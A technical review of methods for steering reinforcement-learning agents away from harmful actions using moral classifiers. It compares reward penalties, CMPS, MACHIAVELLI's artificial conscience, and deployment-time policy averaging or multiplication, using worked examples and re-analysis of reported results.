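The reward-penalty version subtracted 0.5 points from the reward whenever the agent took a flagged action. With the classifier it reduced immorality to 2.15, and with the oracle to 1.26. CMPS did better in both cases, but the two methods used penalties of very different sizes. At the park junction, once the robot has fully learned from a reward penalty of 0.5, its Q-value for crossing is 1.5, and it crosses with probability 0.55 instead of 0.67. Under CMPS the probability is 0.0001. A softmax agent with perfect labels would therefore go on doing a good deal of harm under the smaller penalty, whichever route the feedback took. (The oracle version improved by more than this example suggests, perhaps because a penalty in the reward also lowers the value of earlier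 actions that lead to the harmful one.)

Hendrycks and colleagues report results for only one size of reward penalty. Reward shaping left completion at 3.68%, the same as without shaping, so they had room to try a larger penalty. A penalty of 10 in the reward might have come much closer to CMPS, or it might have made the agent avoid whole regions of the game. A fair test would vary both penalties and compare the harm done at equal levels of completion. The experiment shows that a near-total ban applied when the agent chooses an action can lower its score only slightly at this level of play, but without that test it doesn't show that feedback works better on the choice of action than in the reward.

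Better labels reduced immorality more than switching from reward shaping to policy shaping did. Starting from a reward penalty based on the classifier, switching to CMPS lowered immorality by 0.25, while replacing the classifier with the oracle lowered it by 0.89. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that reward shaping has the advantage of taking an action's consequences into account, because the penalty comes after the action, and they suggest combining the two methods.

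### Whether the penalty enters what the agent learns

CMPS is policy shaping under Najar and Chetouani's distinction only if the learning update doesn't use the reduced Q-values. That update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, but Hendrycks and colleagues' equation doesn't show whether that maximum is taken before or after the subtraction.

The difference appears one step before the park junction. Suppose the step to the junction earns no reward and the discount factor is 0.5. If learning uses the original Q-values, the best value at the junction is 2, for crossing, so the step is worth 1, even though the ban will stop the robot from crossing. If learning uses the reduced values, the best value at the junction is 1, for taking the path, so the step is worth 0.5, which is what the robot can expect to gain.

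With reduced values, a state's best value also drops by 10 when the classifier flags every action there. The drop spreads back to the actions that lead to that state, much as a penalty in the reward would, so the agent could learn to avoid situations in which it can only do harm. With the original Q-values, it would not learn this and would enter such situations whenever it expected to gain points there.

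The two Delft theses, which built on the code that Hendrycks and colleagues released, suggest different answers to whether the moral penalty affects what the agent learns. Șerbănescu states that the moral score does not modify the learned Q-values and that the agent learns only from progress in the game. Lubbers reports having to change the network's "forward" method, which produces the network's output, to calculate the new Q-values. A learning update would ordinarily call this method too, so it would use the reduced values unless the program switches the penalty off for that call. Lubbers does not say whether it does. Anyone reusing the method should check the code before saying that the trained agent learned from the task reward alone.

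### An artificial conscience with three kinds of harm

In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues extended this approach in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Mujtaba and colleagues describe the resulting agent, which its designers say has an "artificial conscience". The language model DeBERTa scores each action separately for immorality, disutility (reducing other characters' wellbeing) and power-seeking. The classifier considers both the scene and the action, so it can in principle distinguish stealing an object from simply picking it up.

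Each score has its own threshold and its own weight. An action loses the weight of every kind of harm for which its score exceeds the threshold:

shaped value of a = Q(s, a) − sum of the weights of all flagged kinds of harm

When Mujtaba and colleagues trained such agents for comparison with their own method, they used settings of 1, 1 and 2, apparently for these three weights. If so, the penalty makes flagged actions less likely without ruling them out. One flag of weight 1 reduces an action's softmax probability, relative to unflagged actions, to 37% of what it would otherwise be, and all three flags, with a total weight of 4, reduce it to about 2%. Separate weights let a designer treat power-seeking as worse than rudeness, for example, but the designer has to set them before training. The agents trained with these penalties did less harm than unshaped ones and scored slightly lower.

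Mujtaba and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each of the narrower attributes in the benchmark, such as deception, killing and stealing. They used ModernBERT, a newer language model that needs much less computation, and gave it both the scene and the action. The classifiers were right 88.8% of the time on average and detected 89.6% of the cases in which an attribute was present. The researchers cared most about the detection rate, because a missed case can become a violation.

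When an attribute is rare, a classifier with a high detection rate can still raise many false alarms. For killing, the data contained nearly 100 positive examples and almost 20,000 negative ones. A classifier that caught 90% of the positives and wrongly flagged 11% of the negatives would produce about 90 correct flags and 2,200 false ones. A 10-point ban on flagged actions would then rule out many innocent ones. Mujtaba and colleagues instead use the classifiers' outputs to adjust probabilities, so a false alarm makes an action less likely without excluding it.

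### Stronger judges and their cost

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are now old models, and the CMPS figures show what a weak classifier could do in 2021. Ammanabrolu and colleagues soon tried a stronger model, Delphi, on the same 25 games. Delphi has 11 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. They considered it computationally infeasible to run Delphi at every step, so they used it once, before the agent began to learn, to train the small model that proposes commands.

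That small model learns from records of people and programs playing other text games. Delphi estimates the probability that each recorded command is bad, and the training procedure multiplies the command's influence by 1 minus this probability. A command with a 90% estimated probability of being bad therefore has only a tenth as much influence as a harmless one. The trained model proposes fewer harmful commands to the agent, which chooses from those proposals. The researchers report 25% less harmful behaviour than strong earlier methods, and 4% better task performance. The method uses a stronger judge than CMPS and also uses it differently, so these results alone don't show how much CMPS would gain from Delphi. The harm scores also count only whether acts are good or bad, not how serious they are, so they can't be compared directly with the 1.90 for CMPS.

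*Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) reduces the cost in another way, by using a large language model only to create training data. The large model reviews long stretches of an agent's behaviour in batches and identifies the steps that helped carry out an instruction. A small feedback model learns to reproduce these judgments, and the agent improves its policy from the actions that this model classifies as desirable.

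Language models can also take over the teacher's original role of helping an agent with its task. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024) argue that human guidance takes too much time and money in large applications. They trained BERT, another language model, to recommend actions in two small grid worlds where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. The training data came from an oracle. BERT's final accuracy was 93% in the smaller grid, where the data covered 15,000 states, and 90% in the larger one, where it covered 21,500.

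The remaining errors matter because language models are often confident when they are wrong. To detect doubtful advice, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison ran BERT several times on the same state, each time with a random tenth of its units switched off, and averaged the recommended probabilities. When the averaged probabilities are spread over several actions, the agent relies more on its own policy. In their tests, this worked better than using BERT's advice without the check or reducing its influence on a fixed schedule. All runs used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to chance. Training BERT also required an oracle that already knew the best action, which a designer would not have for a new task.

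Other researchers have put the judgements of language models into the reward. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) built a potential-based reward from these judgements. Their agents learned faster than with common alternatives, even when the language model made many ranking errors. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) also uses the potential form, so a mistaken language model cannot change which policy is best. A classifier's objection to profitable theft, like the gardener's objection to crossing the flower bed, could not take this form, because it has to change which policy is best.

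## Changing a trained agent's choices at deployment

The artificial conscience is part of an agent's training, so the designer has to decide beforehand how much each kind of harm should count. Mujtaba and colleagues trained their agents on game points alone and used classifiers to change the agents' choices afterwards. Agents shaped this way did much less harm than unshaped ones but lost most of their skill at the games. Agents trained with the artificial conscience did about as little harm overall as the shaped agents and kept over 90% of their points.

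### From classifier scores to action probabilities

The researchers first trained a separate agent for each game with Q-learning, using one neural network to encode the scene and another to encode the available actions. Each agent trained for 50,000 steps with points as its only reward, and its parameters then stayed fixed. A softmax over the agent's Q-values gives its own policy.

The researchers trained a ModernBERT classifier for each attribute on pairs of a scene and an action from games not used for testing. They left out pairs on which the human annotators disagreed. Because harmful actions are rare, they drew equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

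For every action in a scene, a classifier produces a raw score. A positive score means that the attribute is probably present, and a negative score means that it is probably absent. To steer an agent away from the attribute, the program reverses the signs and applies a softmax:

feedback probability of a = exp(−score of a) / sum of exp(−score of b) over all actions b

In the resulting feedback policy, the actions with the lowest scores have the highest probabilities. The program then takes a weighted average of the two policies:

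shaped probability of a = (1 − α) × agent's probability of a + α × feedback probability of a

The shaping strength α ranges from 0, which leaves the agent's policy unchanged, to 1, which discards it. Mujtaba and colleagues average the two policies and cite Griffith and colleagues for this step, although the latter's method, Advise, multiplies them.

At the junction in the park, the delivery robot crosses the flower bed with probability 0.67, follows the path with probability 0.24 and stands still with probability 0.09. Suppose a classifier for property damage gives crossing a score of 3 and the other two actions −1 each. The feedback policy then assigns the three actions probabilities of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.50, and the average depends on α as follows.

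| α | Cross | Path | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At α = 1 the robot almost never crosses the flower bed, but it stands still half the time. The classifier's scores contain no information about parcels, so the feedback policy gives the same probability to a useful harmless action and a useless one. As the designer gives the classifier more weight, the robot uses less of what it has learned about deliveries.

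### Ten games and a random player

The 134 games in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark contain more than 572,000 scenes, with annotations showing which actions earn points and which do harm. The annotations cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, four kinds of power-seeking (physical, economic, social and through influence on wellbeing) and disutility. Mujtaba and colleagues used the ten most frequent violations, all four kinds of power-seeking and disutility.

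They tested their method on ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, because each agent needed several hours of training. They first excluded two games with more than 2,000 scenes, then chose games that together gave good coverage of the ten kinds of violation, rejecting any game that didn't offer opportunities for all ten. Other games in the collection may lack opportunities for some kinds.

Mujtaba and colleagues give an example from *Avatar of the Wolf*, one of the ten games. The player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck to save resources or take his water and other supplies and leave him alive. A classifier for killing should steer the agent toward the second action. But that action is also theft, so a classifier for stealing might steer the agent toward the first.

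Every agent played each game ten times. The researchers report points as a percentage of those available, and harm as a percentage of the harm done by an agent that acts at random. A killing score of 50, for example, means that an agent killed half as often as the random agent.

### What false alarms do to the choice of action

Despite their accuracy of 88.8% and detection rate of 89.6%, the classifiers had an average F1 score of only 24.4%. F1 combines the detection rate, also called recall, with precision, which is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct:

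F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall was high, so precision must have been low. The last column below gives the precision calculated from the recall and F1 that Mujtaba and colleagues report.

| Attribute | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 95.1% | 96.3% | 61.3% | 45% |
| Deception | 90.6% | 85.3% | 43.5% | 29% |
| Killing | 92.5% | 94.2% | 20.3% | 11% |
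| Stealing | 91.6% | 97.6% | 11.7% | 6% |
| Unfair treatment | 67.0% | 66.7% | 2.6% | 1% |

About nine out of ten actions that the killing classifier marked as killing were not killing. The classifier's accuracy doesn't reflect this, because killing is so rare in the data that always predicting "no killing" would be right more than 99% of the time.

In these games the agent has to choose an action from the list, so any probability taken from one action goes to the others. Mujtaba and colleagues consider false alarms the lesser risk because they expect them to make an agent more conservative, which would be true if the agent could decline to act.

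If the classifier wrongly marks an action as harmful in a scene with no harmful actions, the agent loses a harmless option, which may have been the best one. If a scene has one harmful and one harmless action and the classifier gives both the same high score, the softmax gives each a probability of 0.5, so the scores don't steer the agent away from the harmful action. The researchers suggest adjusting the classification thresholds in future work, but the current method has no threshold to adjust because the softmax uses the raw scores.

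The lack of a threshold also matters when the classifier marks no action as harmful. Suppose two harmless actions have scores of −6 and −4, which correspond to estimated probabilities of 0.2% and 2% that the action is a killing. After the signs are reversed, the softmax gives the first action a probability of 0.88 and the second 0.12, so the feedback policy strongly prefers one of two actions that a designer would consider equally safe. Hendrycks and colleagues found that using raw scores without a threshold increased harm and reduced progress, although this change also weakened the penalty for moderate scores.

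F1 is an incomplete guide to how well a classifier will steer an agent, because it is calculated from yes-or-no answers over the whole data set, while the softmax depends on the differences between the scores of actions in the same scene. A classifier with many false alarms can still steer well if it gives the truly harmful action the highest score in its scene.

### Harm and points compared with other agents

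Mujtaba and colleagues compared the shaped agents with a random agent, the unshaped base agent, agents trained with the artificial conscience, and an oracle that used the benchmark's annotations to avoid harm. They also included two agents built on the language model LLaMA 2 7B, asking one to earn points and the other to behave like a good person.

| Agent | Points | Total violations | Total power-seeking |
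|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Base agent | 29.67 | 162.05 | 163.67 |
| Shaped, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 103.1 |
| Shaped, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| Shaped, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 89.9 |
| Shaped, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.65 | 105.70 | 106.31 |
| Language model, asked for points | 12.84 | 103.58 | 100.96 |
| Language model, asked to be good | 12.39 | 96.98 | 99.35 |
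| Oracle | 13.1 | 82.3 | 89.4 |

The researchers conclude that their shaped agents behave more ethically than the base agent, the language models and the conscience-trained agents. They cite a fall of 62 points in violations and 67.3 in power-seeking at α = 0.5. Both figures follow from the table, but they are relative to the base agent, which did far more harm than any other agent in the comparison. At α = 0.5, the shaped agents committed as many violations as an agent choosing at random.

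Shaping compares less favourably with the artificial conscience. At α = 0.2, the shaped agents had almost the same total violations as the conscience-trained agents (106.0 against 105.7) but earned 19.2% of the points instead of 27.65%. Random play earns about 12%, so the drop in skill is larger than the difference in points suggests. The conscience-trained agents kept 89% of the base agent's advantage over random play, while the shaped agents kept 41% at α = 0.2 and 20% at α = 0.5.

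At higher strengths, the shaped agents had total violations only 6 to 11 points lower than the conscience-trained agents did, and they played little better than at random. The comparison also includes only one setting of the conscience. Larger penalties during training might have lowered the conscience-trained agents' total violations further while still scoring more points than the shaped agents.

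LLaMA 2 7B came out in 2023 and scored barely more points than random play, so it is a weak baseline, and these results are little evidence of how current language models would behave. Having the model write out its reasoning first did not raise its score. Still, when asked to be good, it committed fewer total violations than the shaped agents at α = 0.5, without any classifiers.

Better classifiers alone would not restore the lost points. Even with correct labels, the oracle scored 13.1, as it also chose actions without regard to points. Mujtaba and colleagues point out that some scenes require a violation before the player can progress, which explains part of the loss in any agent that avoids harm.

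### Targeting one kind of harm

The results for single attributes are much better than the totals. Each agent in the main comparison was shaped to reduce only one attribute, and the total-violation figures are averages over agents with different targets. The table below gives each attribute's score for the agent that targeted it.

| Attribute | Base agent | Artificial conscience | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Oracle |
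|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 162 | 102 | 101 | 50 | 30 |
| Intending harm | 172 | 114 | 75 | 47 | 29 |
| Non-physical harm | 185 | 124 | 89 | 59 | 16 |
| Deception | 142 | 98 | 79 | 65 | 34 |
| Stealing | 134 | 105 | 93 | 71 | 43 |
| Unfair treatment | 172 | 121 | 100 | 90 | 23 |

An agent steered away from killing at α = 1 killed half as often as the random agent. Steering an agent away from intending harm at α = 0.5 lowered its score for intended harm well below that of the agent trained with an artificial conscience. Shaping at deployment can therefore reduce one particular harm more than the artificial conscience did, if the designer can accept a large loss of points.

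But no single agent achieved all the scores in a column. The agent that killed half as often may have deceived people as much as before, which would explain why total violations at α = 1 fell only to 94.7. The artificial conscience, by contrast, used one agent per game for its whole column. At α = 1 the trained agent also has no influence on the choice of action, so the figures in that column measure only how well the classifier selects actions, and an untrained agent would get the same scores.

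Unfair treatment still had the highest score of the attributes in the table at α = 1. Its classifier was also the least accurate, at 67%. The oracle reduced the score to 23, so much of the harm remaining for this attribute at α = 1 comes from the classifier's mistakes.

### How much of the improvement comes from steering

Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the base agents towards each kind of harm by keeping the signs of the classifier scores instead of reversing them. At α = 0.2, these agents earned 19.3% of the points and had total violations of 107.8, compared with 19.2% and 106.0 for the agents steered away from harm.

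The direction of steering therefore made almost no difference to the totals at this strength. Violations fell from the base agent's 162 to about 107 even when the classifiers favoured harmful actions. Some of the targeted attributes show the same pattern. Agents steered towards killing at α = 0.2 had a killing score of 117, lower than the base agent's 162.

The researchers suggest that the base agent already committed so many violations that there was little room for more, and that false alarms may have distorted the results. A high starting point could explain why harm did not rise, but not why it fell by a third.

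A more likely explanation is that averaging with any policy that ignores points disrupts the routes the agent has learned. If a route requires 20 correct choices and the shaped agent makes each with probability 0.9, it completes the route 12% of the time. The games often award points for harmful acts, so an agent that leaves its route also avoids many of the violations along it. Some playthroughs may also become shorter, which reduces the number of violations because the benchmark counts them over the whole game. Mujtaba and colleagues note that loops between scenes can lengthen or shorten a playthrough and change the points earned.

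A simple control would average the base agent's policy with equal probabilities for all actions. If this also lowered violations to about 107 at α = 0.2, the classifiers would explain little of the reduction at that strength. The paper's tables include no such agent. They also include no results between α = 0 and α = 0.2, the range in which the base agent lost more than a third of its points and most of its extra harm disappeared. A designer who wanted to keep most of an agent's skill would need results from that range.

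Steering had a clear effect at higher strengths. The gap between agents steered away from an attribute and agents steered towards it at the same α shows the classifier's contribution. The scores at α = 0.8 were as follows:

| Attribute | Base agent | Steered away | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 142 | 71 | 159 |
| Intending harm | 172 | 63 | 156 |
| Killing | 162 | 74 | 144 |
| Stealing | 134 | 88 | 137 |
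| Trespassing | 197 | 92 | 121 |
| Unfair treatment | 172 | 103 | 102 |

When the researchers reversed the direction, the classifiers for deception and intending harm more than doubled the score. The direction had no effect for unfair treatment, which fits a classifier whose positive answers are almost always wrong. The entire fall from 172 to about 102 must have come from something other than steering away from unfairness. Someone comparing the shaped agent only with the base agent would have attributed that fall to the classifier.

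### Differences between the games

Mujtaba and colleagues found that shaping statistically significantly reduced most attributes across the ten games. The reductions in money-related power-seeking, stealing, spying and trespassing were not significant, which the researchers attribute to the small number of games and the large variation in the base agent's behaviour.

The base agent's scores varied widely across games. Its trespassing score had a mean of 197 and a standard deviation of 325, and its killing score had a mean of 162 and a standard deviation of 190. Because scores cannot be negative, the agent must have trespassed more than six times as often as the random agent in at least one game. The shaped agents were much more consistent at α = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 22 for both attributes. But with only ten games, one or two in which the base agent behaved very badly can account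 for much of the average improvement. Results for each game, or medians, would show how typical the improvement was.

The tests compared the shaped agents only with the base agent, so they don't show whether the differences from the conscience-trained agents or from random play were larger than chance would produce. The margins beside the totals, such as 100.1 ± 4.0, don't show this either, because they measure how much the totals varied between agents aimed at different attributes, not between games. The researchers also appear to have trained only one base agent per game, so another training run might have produced somewhat different results.

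The main results table gives physical-harm scores of 85.16 at α = 0.5 and 61.87 at α = 1, but the significance table in the appendix gives 104 and 91. The two tables match on every other attribute. The version Mujtaba and colleagues published at AAAI 2026 keeps the main-table figures.

The main-table figures are probably correct. In a separate table of intermediate strengths, physical harm falls from 104 at α = 0.2 to 90 at 0.4, 82 at 0.6 and 75 at 0.8. The main table's scores of 85 at 0.5 and 62 at 1 fit this trend, but the appendix's scores of 104 and 91 don't. If the researchers used the appendix figures in their significance test, the result for physical harm needs checking.

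### Harms that rise and fall together

Reducing one attribute can change others. Mujtaba and colleagues measured these links with Spearman correlations, which show whether agents that rank higher on one attribute tend to rank higher on another. Killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, stealing and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together. Deception and spying tended to fall as killing, physical harm, non-physical harm and power-seeking rose.

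The first pattern comes partly from the definitions. Under the benchmark's instructions, annotators mark every killing as physical harm too, so avoiding killing automatically removes some physical harm. Deception and killing probably move in opposite directions because of the choices the games offer, as the researchers suggest. Where a player can get past a guard by killing him or lying to him, an agent steered away from killing will lie more often. These links depend on how the games' scenes are written, so a designer working on another task would have to measure them again.

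A designer could try to avoid such substitutions by targeting several attributes at once. For this, the program computes a feedback policy for each attribute and takes their average, with equal weights, before combining the result with the agent's policy. Each added attribute reduces the influence of the others. Suppose the robot at the junction has the classifier for property damage and nine more classifiers that find no difference between the three actions. Those nine each give crossing the flower bed a probability of one third, so the averaged feedback policy gives it

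(0.01 + 9 × 0.33) / 10 ≈ 0.30

Even at α = 1, the robot would cross the flower bed 30% of the time, compared with 1% when it used the property-damage classifier alone. The other nine classifiers detect nothing, and together they almost cancel the property-damage classifier's effect.

The researchers tested pairs drawn from deception, physical harm and non-physical harm at α = 0.5, and the results show some of this dilution. Deception scored 79 as the only target, but 88 to 90 when the agent also had to reduce physical or non-physical harm. Physical harm scored 85 as a single target and 93 to 100 as one of two. Total violations averaged 96.8 for pairs and 100.1 for single targets, but they varied widely between pairs. Mujtaba and colleagues identify equal weighting as a limitation and leave unequal weights for future work. Unequal weights would help a designer who cared most about one attribute,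 but raising one weight still lowers the share of the rest.

### Reversing what the artificial conscience taught

The researchers also tested whether shaping could undo earlier training by steering the conscience-trained agents towards each kind of harm. They consider this ability useful because the original training may have discouraged the wrong behaviour, or a new setting may call for behaviour that was previously undesirable. Deception, for instance, is part of playing some games well.

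| Attribute | Artificial conscience alone | Steered towards harm, α = 0.8 | Base agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 102 | 163 | 162 |
| Intending harm | 114 | 164 | 172 |
| Deception | 98 | 162 | 142 |
| Stealing | 105 | 137 | 134 |
| Trespassing | 102 | 116 | 197 |
| Unfair treatment | 121 | 108 | 172 |

Steering brought the targeted attribute back to roughly the base agent's level or beyond it for killing, intending harm, deception and stealing. It had a small effect on trespassing, and the score for unfair treatment fell when it should have risen.

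This experiment shows that shaping at deployment can override training for one chosen attribute, but it did not restore the agent from before the conscience. Total violations rose only from 105.7 to 110.6, far below the base agent's 162, and points fell from 27.65 to 14.6. The base agent did harm because harm often earned points, whereas the reversed agent did one kind of harm because shaping with a classifier steered it towards that kind.

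The experiment also implies that whoever controls the shaping program can make it encourage killing instead of protecting against it by changing one sign. The agent's earlier moral training does not prevent this. For security, a system that relied on this method would need to restrict who can change the direction and strength of shaping.

Steering conscience-trained agents away from harm reduced their total violations only slightly. At α = 0.2, violations fell from 105.7 to 104.0, while points fell from 27.65 to 18.3. Individual attributes improved more; killing, for example, fell from 102 to 90. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already changed the agents' action probabilities and left less harm to remove. Because these agents were already fairly well behaved, their large loss of points is further evidence that averaging itself damages their play.

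### Follow-up work in 2026

No independent replication of the ten-game experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also uses MACHIAVELLI games, but to test a different way of controlling an agent, in which several overseers score each action from 0 to 10 for different ethical qualities. It detects violations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model than ModernBERT. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the 2025 study and applies deployment-time changes to fairness.

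The closest follow-up, by the same research group, is *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026). It applies the weighted average to agents that defend a simulated computer network. An attacker tries to take over machines, and the defender can monitor them, remove malicious software, set up decoys or restore a machine to its original state. The smallest network has 16 machines, including three critical servers that were deliberately left out of the defender's reward. An agent trained on that reward alone ignored those servers, so the researchers used shaping to make it protect them.

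They calculated how much each action would protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the servers, instead of training a language classifier, and gave higher probabilities to actions closer to the best possible score. The unshaped agent chose actions that served the chosen objective on 0% of steps, compared with about 51% at α = 0.5 and about 100% at α = 1.

The formula predicts a nearly straight line between these points. If the agent's own policy never chooses a protective action and the feedback policy almost always does, their weighted average chooses one with a probability close to α. The result confirms that the designer can set the share of protective actions precisely in such a case, but it provides little evidence about how well shaping works with false alarms like those in the text games. A rule that switched α between 0 and 1 according to whether an attacker had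 compromised a relevant server raised the share only to about 0.52.

The study also included agents trained with a reward bonus for protecting the servers. On the smallest network, these agents chose protective actions on about 91% of steps. They often limited damage to the servers more than any other agents did, and they gave up less of the original reward than agents shaped at α = 1. As in the text games, changing the training preserved more of the agent's performance than averaging at deployment.

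That advantage partly reversed in larger networks. With up to 61 machines, the reward-trained agents' share of protective actions fell sharply, while the shaped agents' share stayed about the same. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus became too rare or too weak to learn from as the number of possible states and actions grew. Shaping did not require the agent to learn that objective, but the reward lost to shaping also rose steeply with network size. The researchers trained five agents for each experiment, which gives a better idea of the variation between training runs than the text-game study did.

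## Choosing how to combine feedback with the agent's policy

Mujtaba and colleagues averaged the classifier's probabilities with the agent's. Griffith and colleagues multiplied the two in Advise, and Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted 10 points from the Q-value of every flagged action. With the same agent and classifier, averaging may leave a harmful action common when the other two rules almost eliminate it.

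### Three rules at the flower bed

At the junction in the park, crossing the flower bed, following the path and standing still have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. A softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose a classifier for property damage now gives the three actions scores of 3, −2 and −2, where a positive score means that damage is likely. Reversing the signs and applying a softmax gives the feedback policy:

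- crossing: exp(−3) / [exp(−3) + exp(2) + exp(2)] = 0.0498 / 14.83 = 0.00336
- path: exp(2) / 14.83 = 0.498
- standing still: exp(2) / 14.83 = 0.498

Averaging at a shaping strength α of 0.5 takes half of each probability:

- crossing: 0.5 × 0.665 + 0.5 × 0.003 = 0.33
- path: 0.5 × 0.245 + 0.5 × 0.498 = 0.37
- standing still: 0.5 × 0.090 + 0.5 × 0.498 = 0.29

Multiplying gives 0.665 × 0.00336 = 0.0022, 0.245 × 0.498 = 0.122 and 0.090 × 0.498 = 0.045. Dividing each by their sum, 0.169, gives 0.013, 0.72 and 0.27.

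A penalty of 10 for the flagged action changes the Q-values to −8, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 0.0003, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.0001, 0.73 and 0.27.

| Rule | Cross | Path | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Averaging, α = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Multiplying | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The rules also differ in how they treat the two harmless actions. The unshaped robot follows the path 2.7 times as often as it stands still, because it has learned that the path leads to parcels. Multiplication and the penalty keep that ratio, while averaging reduces it to 1.3.

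A higher α would make averaging safer, but the robot would need an α of 0.985 to cross as rarely as it does under multiplication. It would then follow the path 49% of the time and stand still 49% of the time, so it would lose nearly everything it had learned about choosing between the two.

### Averaging works like a coin toss

Averaging the two policies with weight α on the feedback policy gives the same probabilities as tossing a weighted coin at every step. With probability α the agent follows the feedback policy and ignores its Q-values, and otherwise it follows its own policy and ignores the classifier. Even a perfect classifier therefore can't reduce the probability of a harmful action below (1 − α) times its probability under the agent's own policy. Lee, Kondor and Ngo call this kind of averaging a random dictatorship in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep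 Neural Networks* (2025).

Mujtaba and colleagues cite the 2013 Advise paper by Griffith and colleagues for averaging, but its closest method is control sharing, in which feedback determines the action with a certain probability. Griffith and colleagues objected that control sharing never uses both feedback and the agent's policy in one decision, even if the probability of switching exactly matches how reliable each source is, and this objection applies equally to averaging.

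Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2023) give multiplying and averaging clearer names in *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning*, calling the product "policy intersection" and the sum "policy union". They tested only the intersection. Mujtaba and colleagues tested only averaging, so we don't know how many points their agents would have kept in the ten text games if they had multiplied instead.

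### What multiplying maximises

Griffith and colleagues justified multiplication as a way to combine independent evidence. Another justification starts from the designer's goal of a policy that collects as much reward as possible without straying far from the feedback. This requires a way to measure how far the policy strays.

The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each action, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the feedback probability, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the new probability. For a new policy p and a feedback policy f,

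KL(p‖f) = sum over all actions of p(a) × ln[ p(a) / f(a) ]

The result is 0 if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes large when an action is likely under p but very unlikely under f. If the robot keeps its own policy at the junction, the term for crossing is 0.665 × ln(0.665 / 0.00336), or about 3.5.

The designer's aim is then to choose p so as to maximise

sum of p(a) × Q(a) − β × KL(p‖f)

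where β is the price of departing from the feedback. To find the best p, define a candidate policy

g(a) = f(a) × exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q(a) = β × [ ln g(a) − ln f(a) + ln Z ]

Substituting this into the aim cancels the terms in ln f(a) and leaves

β × ln Z − β × KL(p‖g)

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals g. The best policy is therefore g, which is the feedback policy multiplied by the exponential of the scaled Q-value.

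When β is 1, exp(Q) is the agent's softmax policy before rescaling, so g is exactly the product of the two policies. It is also the softmax of

Q(a) + ln f(a)

At the junction, the logarithm of the feedback probability is −5.70 for crossing and −0.70 for each of the other two actions. Multiplying by these probabilities therefore penalizes crossing by 5 points on the log scale relative to the other actions, which is the gap between the classifier's scores of 3 and −2. The penalty is larger when the classifier separates the actions more strongly.

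The following table shows how well each rule meets the designer's aim when β is 1.

| Rule | Expected Q-value | KL divergence from feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, α = 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.27 | −0.23 |
| Multiplying | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Feedback policy alone | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

Multiplying necessarily performs best here, because it is the solution to this problem. The table also shows that averaging does worse than discarding the agent's policy, because averaging is penalized heavily for crossing so often.

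A designer can instead tie the combined policy to the trained agent. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique and colleagues maximise a feedback score minus a penalty for departing from the trained agent. The result is the agent's policy times exp(λ × score), where the strength λ is 1/β. The two versions give the same policy when both strengths are 1, but differ as the strength changes. In this version, setting λ to 0 leaves the trained agent's policy unchanged, which is convenient at deployment. Siddique and colleagues also prove that each achievable limit on the KL divergence corresponds to exactly one strength, so a designer can decide how far the agent may depart from its training and then calculate λ.

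A designer who wants a classifier's objection to count even when the agent favours the action needs to multiply the two sources' probabilities rather than average them. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, explain that an equal average minimises the mean KL divergence from the two sources to the combined policy. That divergence is large when the combined policy neglects an action that either source favours, so crossing remains a likely choice because the agent favours it. Minimising the divergence from the combined policy to the sources instead gives the square root of the product, rescaled, which avoids any action that either source almost excludes. They compare averaging to a logical "or" and multiplying to a logical "and".

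Taking the square root of the product halves the influence of each source, so the robot would cross 8% of the time instead of 1%. The plain product suits sources that provide independent evidence, while the more cautious square root may suit sources that learned from much the same data.

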